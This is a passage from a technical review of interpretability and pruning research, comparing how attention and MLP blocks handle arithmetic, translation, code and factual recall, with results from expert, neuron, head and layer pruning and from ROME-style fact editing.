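| Dense | MLP | 100% | 100% |
| Dense | Attention | 100% | 3.9% |
| Four experts | MLP | 100% | 99.8% |
| Four experts | Attention | 100% | 1.6% |
| Gated | MLP | 100% | 100% |
| Gated | Attention | 100% | 58.5% |

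Attention and the MLP can each learn to add 7. With a dense MLP or experts, only the MLP can learn to add two varying numbers, using random attention to bring them together. This is probably the best evidence in small models that MLPs are particularly suited to arithmetic, because it shows what each part can learn, not just what it happened to learn. The gated MLP is a partial exception because it multiplies two projections of its input, as the MLPs in Llama do. Even when the gated MLP's weights are random, this multiplication sometimes lets attention learn to add the two numbers. The 58.5% is an average over runs with very different results.

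The third task was to count how often each token occurs in a list of ten. No version could do this without its MLP, but the models varied in how much of the counting happened in attention. Smithline and Mascioli trained probes to read the count from the vectors just after attention. The probes were right 75.5% of the time with a dense MLP, 90.3% with experts and 28.2% with a gated MLP. The gated models do most of the counting in the MLP. Zeroing all of the attention or all of the MLP would not have revealed this difference.

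Gating also affects neuron-level studies. In the modular addition models, each neuron in a dense MLP tends to follow one wave (a Fourier feature), but gated neurons mix several. The waves are still present in combinations of neurons, so someone looking only at single neurons could wrongly conclude that a gated model has none. However, Feucht and colleagues found single neurons with clear periods in Llama-3.1-8B, which is also gated.

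The size of the MoE effect to expect in a large language model depends on the width of its experts. Smithline and Mascioli widened the experts of a gated MoE model until each token used about as much computation as in the dense model, which took four times as many MLP weights in total. Accuracy without the MLP fell from 41.7% to 18.3%, not far above the dense model's 11.9%. They do not claim that their figures transfer to large models.

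### Models that mix attention with other sequence layers

Some newer language models replace part of their attention with less compute-intensive layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two of these hybrids in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers with a summary mechanism called linear attention and 6 with full attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has both full attention and a summary mechanism called Mamba-2 in each of its 36 layers.

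The table shows how removing all of one kind affected knowledge (MMLU), maths word problems (GSM8K) and perplexity.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, intact | 48.9% | 35% | 7.6 |
| Without linear-attention layers | 25.0% | 0% | 268,337 |
| Without full-attention layers | 21.4% | 0% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, intact | 56.8% | 40% | 5.6 |
| Without Mamba-2 | 22.4% | 3% | 295 |
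| Without full attention | 22.8% | 0% | 17.7 |

Models fail at maths when either mechanism is missing, but their MMLU accuracy also falls to about the level of guessing, so these results don't show that either mechanism is specific to arithmetic. The Qwen results are particularly hard to interpret because skipping a layer also removes its MLP block. Removing the same number of random layers lowered average accuracy just as much.

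A narrower test in Falcon, where the MLPs stay in place, is more informative. Borobia and colleagues removed either attention or Mamba-2 from only the middle third of the layers. MMLU fell by similar amounts, to 44.1% without attention and 45.4% without Mamba-2, but GSM8K fell to 0% without attention and only to 28% without Mamba-2. We would expect this if full attention in the middle layers delivers the numbers, as it does in Llama-3-8B. But the GSM8K scores come from only 50 problems, and solving them also involves reading a story and writing out the steps. Removing Mamba-2 from the last third hurt maths more than removing attention there (16% against 26% correct), so the summary layers matter as well.

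Borobia and colleagues never removed MLP blocks by themselves and didn't test translation. Their results give some evidence about how hybrids deliver information, but don't show whether MLPs do the arithmetic in these models too.

### How much depends on the architecture

The design of a transformer or the task fixes some of the division of work between attention and MLPs. MLPs can't move information between positions, and in most of the one-layer models attention can't learn to combine two varying numbers without a trained MLP. Either part can do jobs that amount to a fixed lookup table, such as adding a constant to a digit and perhaps replacing a word with its translation. Which part does them seems to depend on how many weights each has and on whether the MLP is dense, gated or split into experts. An engineer therefore can't assume that a map of where one model does its computation applies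 to a model with a different MLP design.

The small models leave mostly open how depth affects the results. In a one-layer transformer, attention runs before the MLP and can't use its output. In a deep model, what later heads attend to can depend on earlier results, so attention can do far more calculation. The small models also learn a single task or a few closely related ones, while a language model has to fit many different tasks, including arithmetic and translation, into the same weights. Researchers could test whether sparse experts move arithmetic into attention at that scale by training two language models on the same text, one dense and one with experts, and repeating the ablations on both.

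## Pruning a model down to one task

If a model uses only some of its parts for a task, an engineer should be able to delete the rest and leave a smaller model that still performs the task. This is a stricter test of sufficiency than patching, because deleted parts supply nothing. But many studies retrain the model after pruning it, so their results reflect what the remaining parts can learn as well as what the original model used them for.

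### Translation models that need few heads

Older results seem to contradict the idea that translation depends heavily on attention, because researchers could remove most of the attention heads from models built for translation. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied an English–Russian model whose encoder has 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

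$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

The first term is the usual training loss, and the sum is the expected number of open gates. A larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, where sentences are much shorter, removing all but four encoder heads lowered it by 0.25 BLEU.

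Voita and colleagues then put gates on the decoder's heads too. The last column shows models trained from the start with the same few heads.

| All heads | Encoder heads | Decoder heads attending to the source | Decoder heads attending to the translation so far | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 14 | 30 | 31 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
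| 58 | 12 | 25 | 21 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The smallest version has 26 of the original 144 heads and loses 0.7 BLEU. Pruning removes encoder heads fastest and tends to keep the heads that attend to the source sentence, which make up nearly half of the 26.

The surviving heads also had time to adapt during pruning, and some that used to attend to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned an English–French model without any retraining and could remove fewer heads. Removing a single encoder head changed BLEU significantly for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases BLEU went up. But when they removed heads together from across the whole model, they could take out only about 20% before quality began to fall sharply.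 Testing heads one at a time therefore greatly overstates how many an engineer can remove together.

Michel and colleagues also reduced each attention layer to its best head. For most layers this hardly affected translation quality, but for the last layer that attends to the source it lowered the model's BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points. Quality collapsed once they had removed more than 60% of the heads attending to the source, but they could remove 80% of either of the other two kinds of head and still get a BLEU score of around 30.

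This largely resolves the puzzle. A task can need attention without needing many heads, and neither study removed attention to the source altogether. Retraining probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, although they also used different models and different ways of choosing heads. The 20% figure is not far from the 10% of heads that Sia and colleagues found unnecessary for translation in general language models.

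### Choosing which experts to keep

In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (May 2026), Martin, Bandarkar and Peng tried the same thing with the MLP part of a general language model. They worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Each of its 24 layers has 32 experts in place of one MLP block, and a router picks four of them for each token. The experts hold over 90% of the model's weights.

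To decide which experts to keep, Martin and colleagues had the model translate sentences from FLORES, a standard collection of translated sentences, and recorded the router's choices. For each token, the router gives the four chosen experts weights that add up to 1. An expert's routing mass is its average weight over all $T$ tokens, with a weight of zero whenever the router passes it over:

$$m_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{t,e}$$

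For example, if the router picks an expert for half of the tokens, with an average weight of 0.3, that expert has a routing mass of 0.15, nearly five times the average of 1/32.

They also let the number of experts vary between layers. Earlier work had found that language-specific processing happens mostly in the first and last layers, so they expected translation to need more experts there. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated $d_\ell$, the difference between the routing masses for target-language text and those for English text, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). With $L$ layers, $E$ experts per layer, $K$ active experts per token and an average of $k$ experts removed per layer, the number to keep in a layer is

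$$c_\ell = K + \frac{d_\ell}{\sum_j d_j}\,\big[L(E-k) - LK\big]$$

Every layer keeps at least the $K$ experts that each token needs, and the formula divides the remaining places among the layers in proportion to $d_\ell$. No layer can keep more than $E$ experts, so any surplus goes to the other layers, also in proportion to $d_\ell$.

Suppose a model has four layers with 32 experts each, four of them active per token, and an engineer wants to remove half of the experts. That leaves 64 experts to divide among the layers. Each layer starts with four, which accounts for 16, and the other 48 are allocated according to the divergences, which are invented for this example.

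| Layer | Divergence | Minimum | Share of the 48 | Total before the cap | Experts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |

Layer 1 would get 36 places but has only 32 experts, so the four spare places go to the other layers. The engineer then keeps the experts with the highest routing mass in each layer.

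### How much of GPT-OSS translation can do without

Martin and colleagues chose the experts using translations from English into German, Japanese, Egyptian Arabic and Bengali. The table gives average scores for German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin on FLORES sentences they had not used to choose experts. The scores come from xCOMET, a model that grades translations from 0 to 1. Outputs that failed completely count as 0.

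| Experts removed | Retrained | From English | Into English | Average | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | .926 | .958 | .942 | 20.9 billion |
| 50% | No | .909 | .951 | .930 | 11.3 billion |
| 68.75% | No | .819 | .899 | .859 | 7.8 billion |
| 68.75% | Yes | .874 | .934 | .904 | 7.8 billion |
| 75% | Yes | .869 | .936 | .902 | 6.6 billion |
| 87.5% | Yes | .812 | .930 | .871 | 4.2 billion |

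Half of the experts can be removed with almost no loss and no retraining. Three of the five languages were not used to choose the experts, so the method doesn't just keep experts for particular languages. Legal, technical and other specialised texts gave similar curves.

The retraining used 10,000 translations written by the original model. Without retraining, the version with 87.5% of its experts removed failed on every input. That version has exactly four experts per layer, so the router can no longer choose between them and only sets their weights. Many failures in heavily pruned models were endless loops or malformed answers, and the translations these models did produce were often still good. So retraining may have mostly restored the model's ability to finish a task rather than its knowledge of languages.

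The abstract's claim that the model recovers its original performance with 75% of experts removed is too strong. The average is still .04 lower, and the loss is .018 from English into German but .094 from English into Russian. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that recovery was also weaker for Egyptian Arabic and Bengali.

The choice of experts matters. In a smaller test on the four languages used for the selection, the intact model scored .883. With half of the experts removed, it scored .864 with the full method, .845 when every layer lost the same number, and .377 when the experts were chosen at random. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing experts by routing mass, and varying the number removed per layer adds a little. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method did well at 50%, but two rival scoring methods did better at higher pruning rates, where quality had already dropped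 a lot under every method.

Martin and colleagues also tested the reverse of their method. Removing the experts with the highest routing mass was worse than removing random ones, and keeping the most experts in the layers with the lowest divergence was worse than treating all layers alike. Doing both made the model collapse earliest. They conclude that many of the experts they normally keep are both necessary for translation and, together with the rest of the model, sufficient for it.

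The control supports that, but it doesn't show that the experts are specific to translation. The experts that the router uses most for translation may be the ones it uses most for everything, and removing those would ruin performance on any task. With 75% of experts removed, the sets kept for two different languages had 74% of their combined experts in common, compared with 16% expected by chance. This overlap could also come from either translation experts shared across languages or general-purpose experts. To distinguish the two, someone would have to use maths problems or ordinary English text to choose which experts to keep, then test the pruned model on translation.

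### What expert pruning leaves untested

The model can still translate after losing seven eighths of its experts, but each token passes through four experts per layer both before and after pruning, so the amount of MLP computation per token doesn't change. The result therefore doesn't show that translation hardly needs MLPs. The pruned model has fewer experts to choose from, and a model that only translates presumably needs fewer options.

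The remaining experts also make up more than half of the smallest pruned model. Removing half of the experts removes about 9.5 billion weights, so all the experts together have about 19 billion. The eighth left in the smallest version has about 2.4 billion of that model's 4.2 billion weights.

Martin and colleagues also didn't prune any attention, so we can't tell from their results whether translation tolerates losing MLP weights better than losing heads. They cite earlier work as evidence that attention matters more for translation, but one of their sources, Bogoychev's frozen-parts experiments, gave mixed results. They tested only translation. Removing half of the experts might harm arithmetic no more than translation, since a model that only adds numbers also doesn't need most of a general model's knowledge.

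### Removing neurons that maths problems use least

For mathematics, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did include other tasks. They pruned MLP neurons from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths or code, and scored each neuron $n$ by

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},n} - \mu_{\text{other},n}}{\sigma_n + \epsilon}$$

For the maths models, $\mu_{\text{target},n}$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on GSM8K word problems, and $\mu_{\text{other},n}$ is the same average on reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue. $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation over all prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Pruning removed the neurons with the lowest scores, with the same share removed from every MLP block. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

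| Neurons removed | 7B model | 7B, after LoRA training | 1.5B model | 1.5B, after LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – | 84.0% | – |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 80.6% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 22.4% | 51.3% |

Removing random neurons did more damage at every level. When Siam and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons instead, the models nearly failed at 5% and got no problems right at about 10%. Performance on reading comprehension and dialogue stayed fairly stable then, and fell most when they removed the neurons with low maths scores. So each group of neurons matters more for the tasks on which it is more active, which is better evidence of specificity than expert pruning provides.

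It is still unclear what the high-scoring neurons do. Siam and colleagues recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, so the score may favour neurons that recognise a maths problem over those that calculate the answer. They left code out of the comparison for the maths models because maths and coding skills may overlap, so the neurons could serve technical text in general. They also tested maths more strictly, requiring exactly right answers, while on the other tasks they measured only how similar in meaning the pruned model's output was to the original's.

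The score also has a weakness that Siam and colleagues point out. It compares activations between tasks but ignores how active a neuron is on maths overall. A neuron whose activation averages 0.5 on maths and 0.8 on the other tasks can get the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, although the maths task uses the first far more. This may partly explain why accuracy falls faster beyond 15 to 20%.

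Pruning also causes one kind of damage that accuracy doesn't measure. With 30% of neurons removed, the 7B maths model failed to stop properly on 99.7% of problems. It often gave a correct answer and then repeated symbols until it reached the length limit, and Siam and colleagues counted those answers as correct. LoRA training reduced the failure rate to 22.8%.

### When removing a layer raises the score

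Naim, Sharma and colleagues (*TELL-TALE*, 2025) pruned whole layers, and some models got better at maths. They tested the model with each layer removed in turn, permanently deleted the layer whose removal gave the highest validation accuracy, and repeated the search until accuracy had fallen too far. On GSM8K-Hard, a selection of the longer GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 39% to 59% with only its third layer removed. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 61.8% with two layers removed.

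A gain of 20 points from deleting a layer suggests that the layer was hurting the model's performance, but not necessarily by interfering with the calculation. When the prompt included eight worked examples, the intact Llama model scored 60.7%, and the search found no layer it could remove without lowering the score. So the intact model could already solve many of these problems, and removing the layer improved its score about as much as showing it examples did.

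One possible explanation is that deleting a layer might make the model write shorter solutions. Naim and colleagues limited solutions to 200 tokens and required the final number after a special marker, so a model that writes long solutions would run out of space before reaching the marker. Counting the unfinished answers before and after pruning would test this guess. Shorter solutions may not explain the whole improvement, because removing one layer still raised the score on MATH500, a set of harder problems, from 44% to 49% with examples in the prompt.

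Naim and colleagues suggest that some layers discard information about the answer. They estimated how much of this information the model's internal vectors contain after each layer, and found sharp drops at several layers. The search had removed some of these layers, but removing all of them gave very poor results, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that a layer is harmful.

The layers to remove also depend on the task and the model. For easy science questions, the search removed five layers from Llama, all in the second half of the model. For maths, it removed layer 3 from Llama and layer 19 from Qwen. Each layer includes both attention and an MLP block, so we can't tell from these results which of the two was responsible.

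### Attention layers and MLP layers in Mistral

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B. They also pruned a version of Mistral tuned for document retrieval, which involves matching a query with relevant texts.

| Task | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP blocks |
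|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.1 billion | 6.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Multiple choice (average of five tests) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Document retrieval (average of 13 tests) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Answering factual questions (NQ-Open) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

The GSM8K scores aren't good evidence that maths depends specifically on MLPs. Removing the MLP blocks takes away almost five times as many weights as removing the attention blocks, and the model can then barely answer questions about facts or stories either, because it has lost the ability to write usable answers of any kind.

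In retrieval, by contrast, removing attention layers does more harm than removing MLP layers, although it removes far fewer weights. This fits the idea that tasks that combine information from many positions rely more on attention. However, this is only tentative evidence, because He and colleagues didn't test translation and the retrieval model was trained differently from the model used for the other tasks.

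Their main finding is that pruned models keep their scores on multiple-choice tests much better than on tasks that require writing. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank a few options once. When it writes, it chooses from the whole vocabulary at every step, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. He and colleagues found that pruning changes the logits only slightly in most layers, but that converting logits into probabilities magnifies the changes, and errors then accumulate as the model writes. For example, if a pruned model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, it will finish a 200-token solution without one only about 13% of the time.

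Translation and written calculations require the model to generate text, so a good score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a pruned model can still do either.

### Pruning a multilingual model for one language

Someone who needs a model only for Spanish might choose what to keep by running the model on Spanish text. Kurz, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, tested this in work published in January 2026. They set half of the individual weights in Llama 3 and Aya 23 models to zero, using text in one of seven languages to choose the weights. One of their two methods, Wanda, scores a weight by

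$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, measured on the chosen text. A large weight on an input that is usually near zero gets a low score.

Pruning with text in the target language always gave the lowest perplexity in that language, but it didn't reliably give the best results on tasks. It was the best choice in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B and 46% for Aya 23 8B. On a Spanish reading test, the intact Llama model scores 72.2%. Its score fell to 55.1% after pruning with Spanish text and 57.3% after pruning with German text. The confidence intervals overlap, so German isn't clearly better, but the choice of language makes up for little of the loss from pruning.

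Kurz and colleagues suggest that the method preserves features of the language but loses the knowledge and reasoning that all languages share. They didn't test translation or maths. Their result is compatible with the success of expert pruning, because Martin and colleagues chose experts while the model was translating, not just processing text in the right language. Naim and colleagues also got much better results when they used accuracy on the task to choose which layers to remove. When they instead chose the layers that changed the residual stream least, removing two cut Llama's score on easy science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

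Another idea is to delete heads that serve only unwanted languages. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked heads one at a time in the last 12 layers of Aya 23 8B and found some that affected answers in only English or only Hindi. With 384 heads and 500 questions per language, some such differences would arise by chance. Naufil also never removed several heads together, which is when Michel and colleagues' translation model began to fail.

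### Savings in memory and speed

What an engineer gains depends mainly on which parts are gone. The table gives one example for each type of pruning.

| What the researchers removed | Memory | Speed | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts in GPT-OSS-20B (Martin and colleagues) | 41.7 to 23.9 GiB | Same computation per token | xCOMET from .942 to .930 |
| 15% of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5 7B (Siam and colleagues) | 14.3 to 12.6 GB | 10% more tokens per second | GSM8K from 94.5% to 89.2% |
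| One layer of Llama-3.1-8B (Naim and colleagues) | About 3% fewer weights | 3% more tokens per second | GSM8K-Hard from 39% to 59%, without examples in the prompt |
| Half of the heads in BERT, a small text classifier (Michel and colleagues) | About a sixth fewer weights | 17.5% faster on large batches, 2% on single inputs | Accuracy falls noticeably beyond 40% |

Expert pruning saves by far the most memory, which could allow a model to run on a cheaper graphics card. It barely speeds up a single request, because each token still uses four experts. Removing neurons, heads or layers reduces computation, but only modestly if the model is to keep working well. Setting scattered weights to zero, as Kurz and colleagues did, saves nothing unless the software or hardware can skip the zeros, because the matrices keep their size.

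### Controls for a claim about one task

An engineer who only wants a smaller model can judge it by its results on realistic inputs, but claiming that the remaining parts are where the model does the task requires more evidence. The first control is to remove the same number of parts of the same kind at random, since many large models can lose a fair number of parts with little harm, whichever parts they are. If the researchers retrain the pruned model, they should retrain the randomly pruned one in the same way, because good results after retraining might only show that the task is easy to relearn. Yu and Ananiadou did this when they pruned Llama-7B for arithmetic, and the randomly pruned model did far worse.

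To show that the parts are specific to the task, researchers also need to test them on other tasks, ideally testing every selection on every task. To compare translation with arithmetic, they would choose experts once with translations and once with sums, then test both pruned models on both tasks. If the translation experts did sums as well as the arithmetic experts, the selection would have found a general core. To compare attention with MLPs, researchers would also need to prune both from the same model and report results for equal numbers of weights.

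For practical use, the most important comparison may be with a small model trained for the task. TranslateGemma-4B, Google's translation model with 4.3 billion weights, scored .945 on the same FLORES test as the pruned versions of GPT-OSS. The pruned version of about the same size scored .871, and the one with 11.3 billion weights scored .930. TranslateGemma was trained on far more than the 10,000 translation examples Martin and colleagues used, so training the pruned models for much longer might close the gap. Pruning a large model is currently the worse option for languages that a good small model already covers.

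## Removing abilities and editing features

An engineer can also prune in the opposite direction, removing what a model needs for one ability and keeping the rest. This is one of three different aims that researchers have when they edit a model:

- Deleting an ability: the model should fail at a whole kind of task, such as writing code, however a user phrases the request.
- Changing a fact: the model should, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle in every context, and leave other landmarks where they are.
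- Changing one feature of a computation: during a single run, the researcher alters one quantity, such as the tens digit of a sum, and the model continues with the altered value.

Success at one aim is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a researcher may be able to change the tens digit of a model's sums while the model can still add. If the model loses its ability to add, the researcher can no longer make that edit because the model no longer computes the digit.

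### Pruning away the ability to predict code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to make models worse at code while keeping their ability to predict general text. They measured the importance of a neuron $n$ for a dataset $D$ by its average absolute activation, then compared its importance for code and for general text:

$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \text{score}(n) = \frac{I(\text{code},n)}{I(\text{text},n) + \epsilon}$$

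Here $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$, and $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. A hypothetical neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on text would score about 3. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until no neurons were left. They recalculated the scores each time because backup components can take over after pruning.

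After each step, they checked how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right. They measured separability as the largest gap at any step between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, removing about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed about 20% of the accuracy on text, a gap of 60 percentage points.

They did this separately for MLP neurons and for what they call attention neurons. An attention neuron is one coordinate of the vector a head gathers from other positions, before the output matrix $W_O$ writes it to the residual stream. The table gives the largest gap for each model. Galactica is another Meta model, and RoBERTa is a small model that fills in missing words.

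| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

In three of the four models, MLP neurons are more specific to code than attention neurons are. Removing whole attention heads was less selective still. With a different accuracy measure and 20 steps, it produced gaps of 15 to 19, compared with 35 to 38 for attention neurons and 39 to 66 for MLP neurons. (OPT and Galactica have identical figures for heads and for MLP neurons in that comparison, so there may be a copying error.)

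This suggests that MLPs are more task-specific than attention, but the finding is tentative. Pythia, the only one of the four models trained without dropout, shows no difference. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots think it may make MLP neurons more specialised, although they had expected the opposite. The models also differ in other ways, so one exception can't establish that dropout is the cause. If it is, the finding wouldn't extend to models trained without it.

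The score may also understate the importance of attention. A head that brings in the numbers in a sum may be just as active when it brings in names, so its activations wouldn't show how much arithmetic depends on it. Bair and colleagues removed heads and measured the damage, and found some with a large, fairly specific effect on maths. In addition, removing attention neurons changes what a head passes on but not which positions it attends to.

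The result depends on the task too. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the experiment, removing the model's ability on general text and keeping its ability on code, some methods of choosing which attention neurons to remove did worse than choosing at random. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from text. In GPT-2 Large, removing 6.5% of the attention neurons and no others cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

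In Llama 2 7B, removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons eliminated toxic outputs and lowered the MMLU score only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But removing the same amount again could drop the score to 0%. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't see this collapse when they pruned only attention neurons. They suspect that the method had removed a few MLP neurons that the whole model relies on, even though those neurons scored as specific to one kind of text.

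They also didn't test whether a little further training would restore the lost ability. We don't know whether the models lost knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text that looks like code, because the test was next-token prediction rather than writing working programs.

### Removing memorised text damages arithmetic

Deleting one ability can reveal which others depend on the same weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model to stop it from reciting its training data and found that the edit also damaged its arithmetic.

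The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised passage can be very sensitive to a few directions. But different passages depend on different directions, so each one looks almost flat when the loss is averaged over millions of tokens. Directions that many texts use stay curved, so removing the flattest directions should remove memorised passages first.

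For each weight matrix $W$ that they edited, they took these steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens and record the inputs to $W$ and the gradients of the loss at its output.
2. Find the main directions of the inputs, $v_i$, and of the gradients, $u_j$, with their average squared sizes $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_j$.
3. Write the matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction:

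$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, v_i u_j^{\top}$$

4. Estimate the curvature of each component as $\mu_i \lambda_j$.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and delete the others.

They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo 2 7B. The table compares the result with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual MLP weights to remove. The figures are percentages.

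| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
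| True/false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Finding errors in translations | 36.0 | 36.0 | 30.8 |

The comparison with BalancedSubnet helps rule out general damage as the explanation. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 23.6, slightly more than the curvature edit (22.8), but harmed arithmetic much less. In one GSM8K problem, the model edited by curvature wrote the same steps as the original model, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. So at least in that case, it could still process the problem and produce the right steps, and failed only at the addition.

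The edit hardly changed the model's knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, but it cut the model's accuracy on who runs a company by 78% relative to its original level. We would expect this if the edit removes weights that the model uses for few texts.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that are rarely needed for other text. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A bag of heuristics would be a third, intermediate possibility, because many of its rules apply to only a small range of numbers.

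The edit supports the idea that arithmetic depends on rather specialised parts of the MLPs. It provides little evidence about translation, since the only related test has the model classify errors rather than translate. Merullo and colleagues didn't apply the method to attention, which might contain equally specialised weights.

### Rewriting a fact in one MLP block

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) aimed to change a single fact without changing others. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using a denoising test they call causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original output of one component at a time to see how much each helped recover the right answer.

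In a test on 1,000 facts, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the last token of the prompt. When models compute sums, attention acts first and the MLPs follow.

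Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP block's second matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, as a table that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that the block produces for a subject, and a value $v$ is the vector it then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. Average the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over many short texts that end with this name. This gives the key $k$.
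2. Search for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$W' = W_{\text{down}} + \frac{C^{-1}k^{\top}\,(v - kW_{\text{down}})}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}$$

The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text (Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia). Multiplying $k$ by $W'$ gives exactly $v$. For any other key $k'$, the block's output moves in the same direction, but only by the fraction

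$$\frac{k'\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}$$

of the change for the Space Needle. If that fraction is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower gets 5% of the edit. The formula thus shows when an edit will spill over to other subjects, which happens when their keys resemble the edited one.

On one standard test, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so getting the new answer is easy. A useful edit also has to work when the prompt is reworded and leave unrelated facts unchanged, which is harder.

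### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this link one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result by

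$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p'(\text{new answer}) - p(\text{new answer})}{1 - p(\text{new answer})}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are probabilities before and after the edit. If tracing finds the right place, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large.

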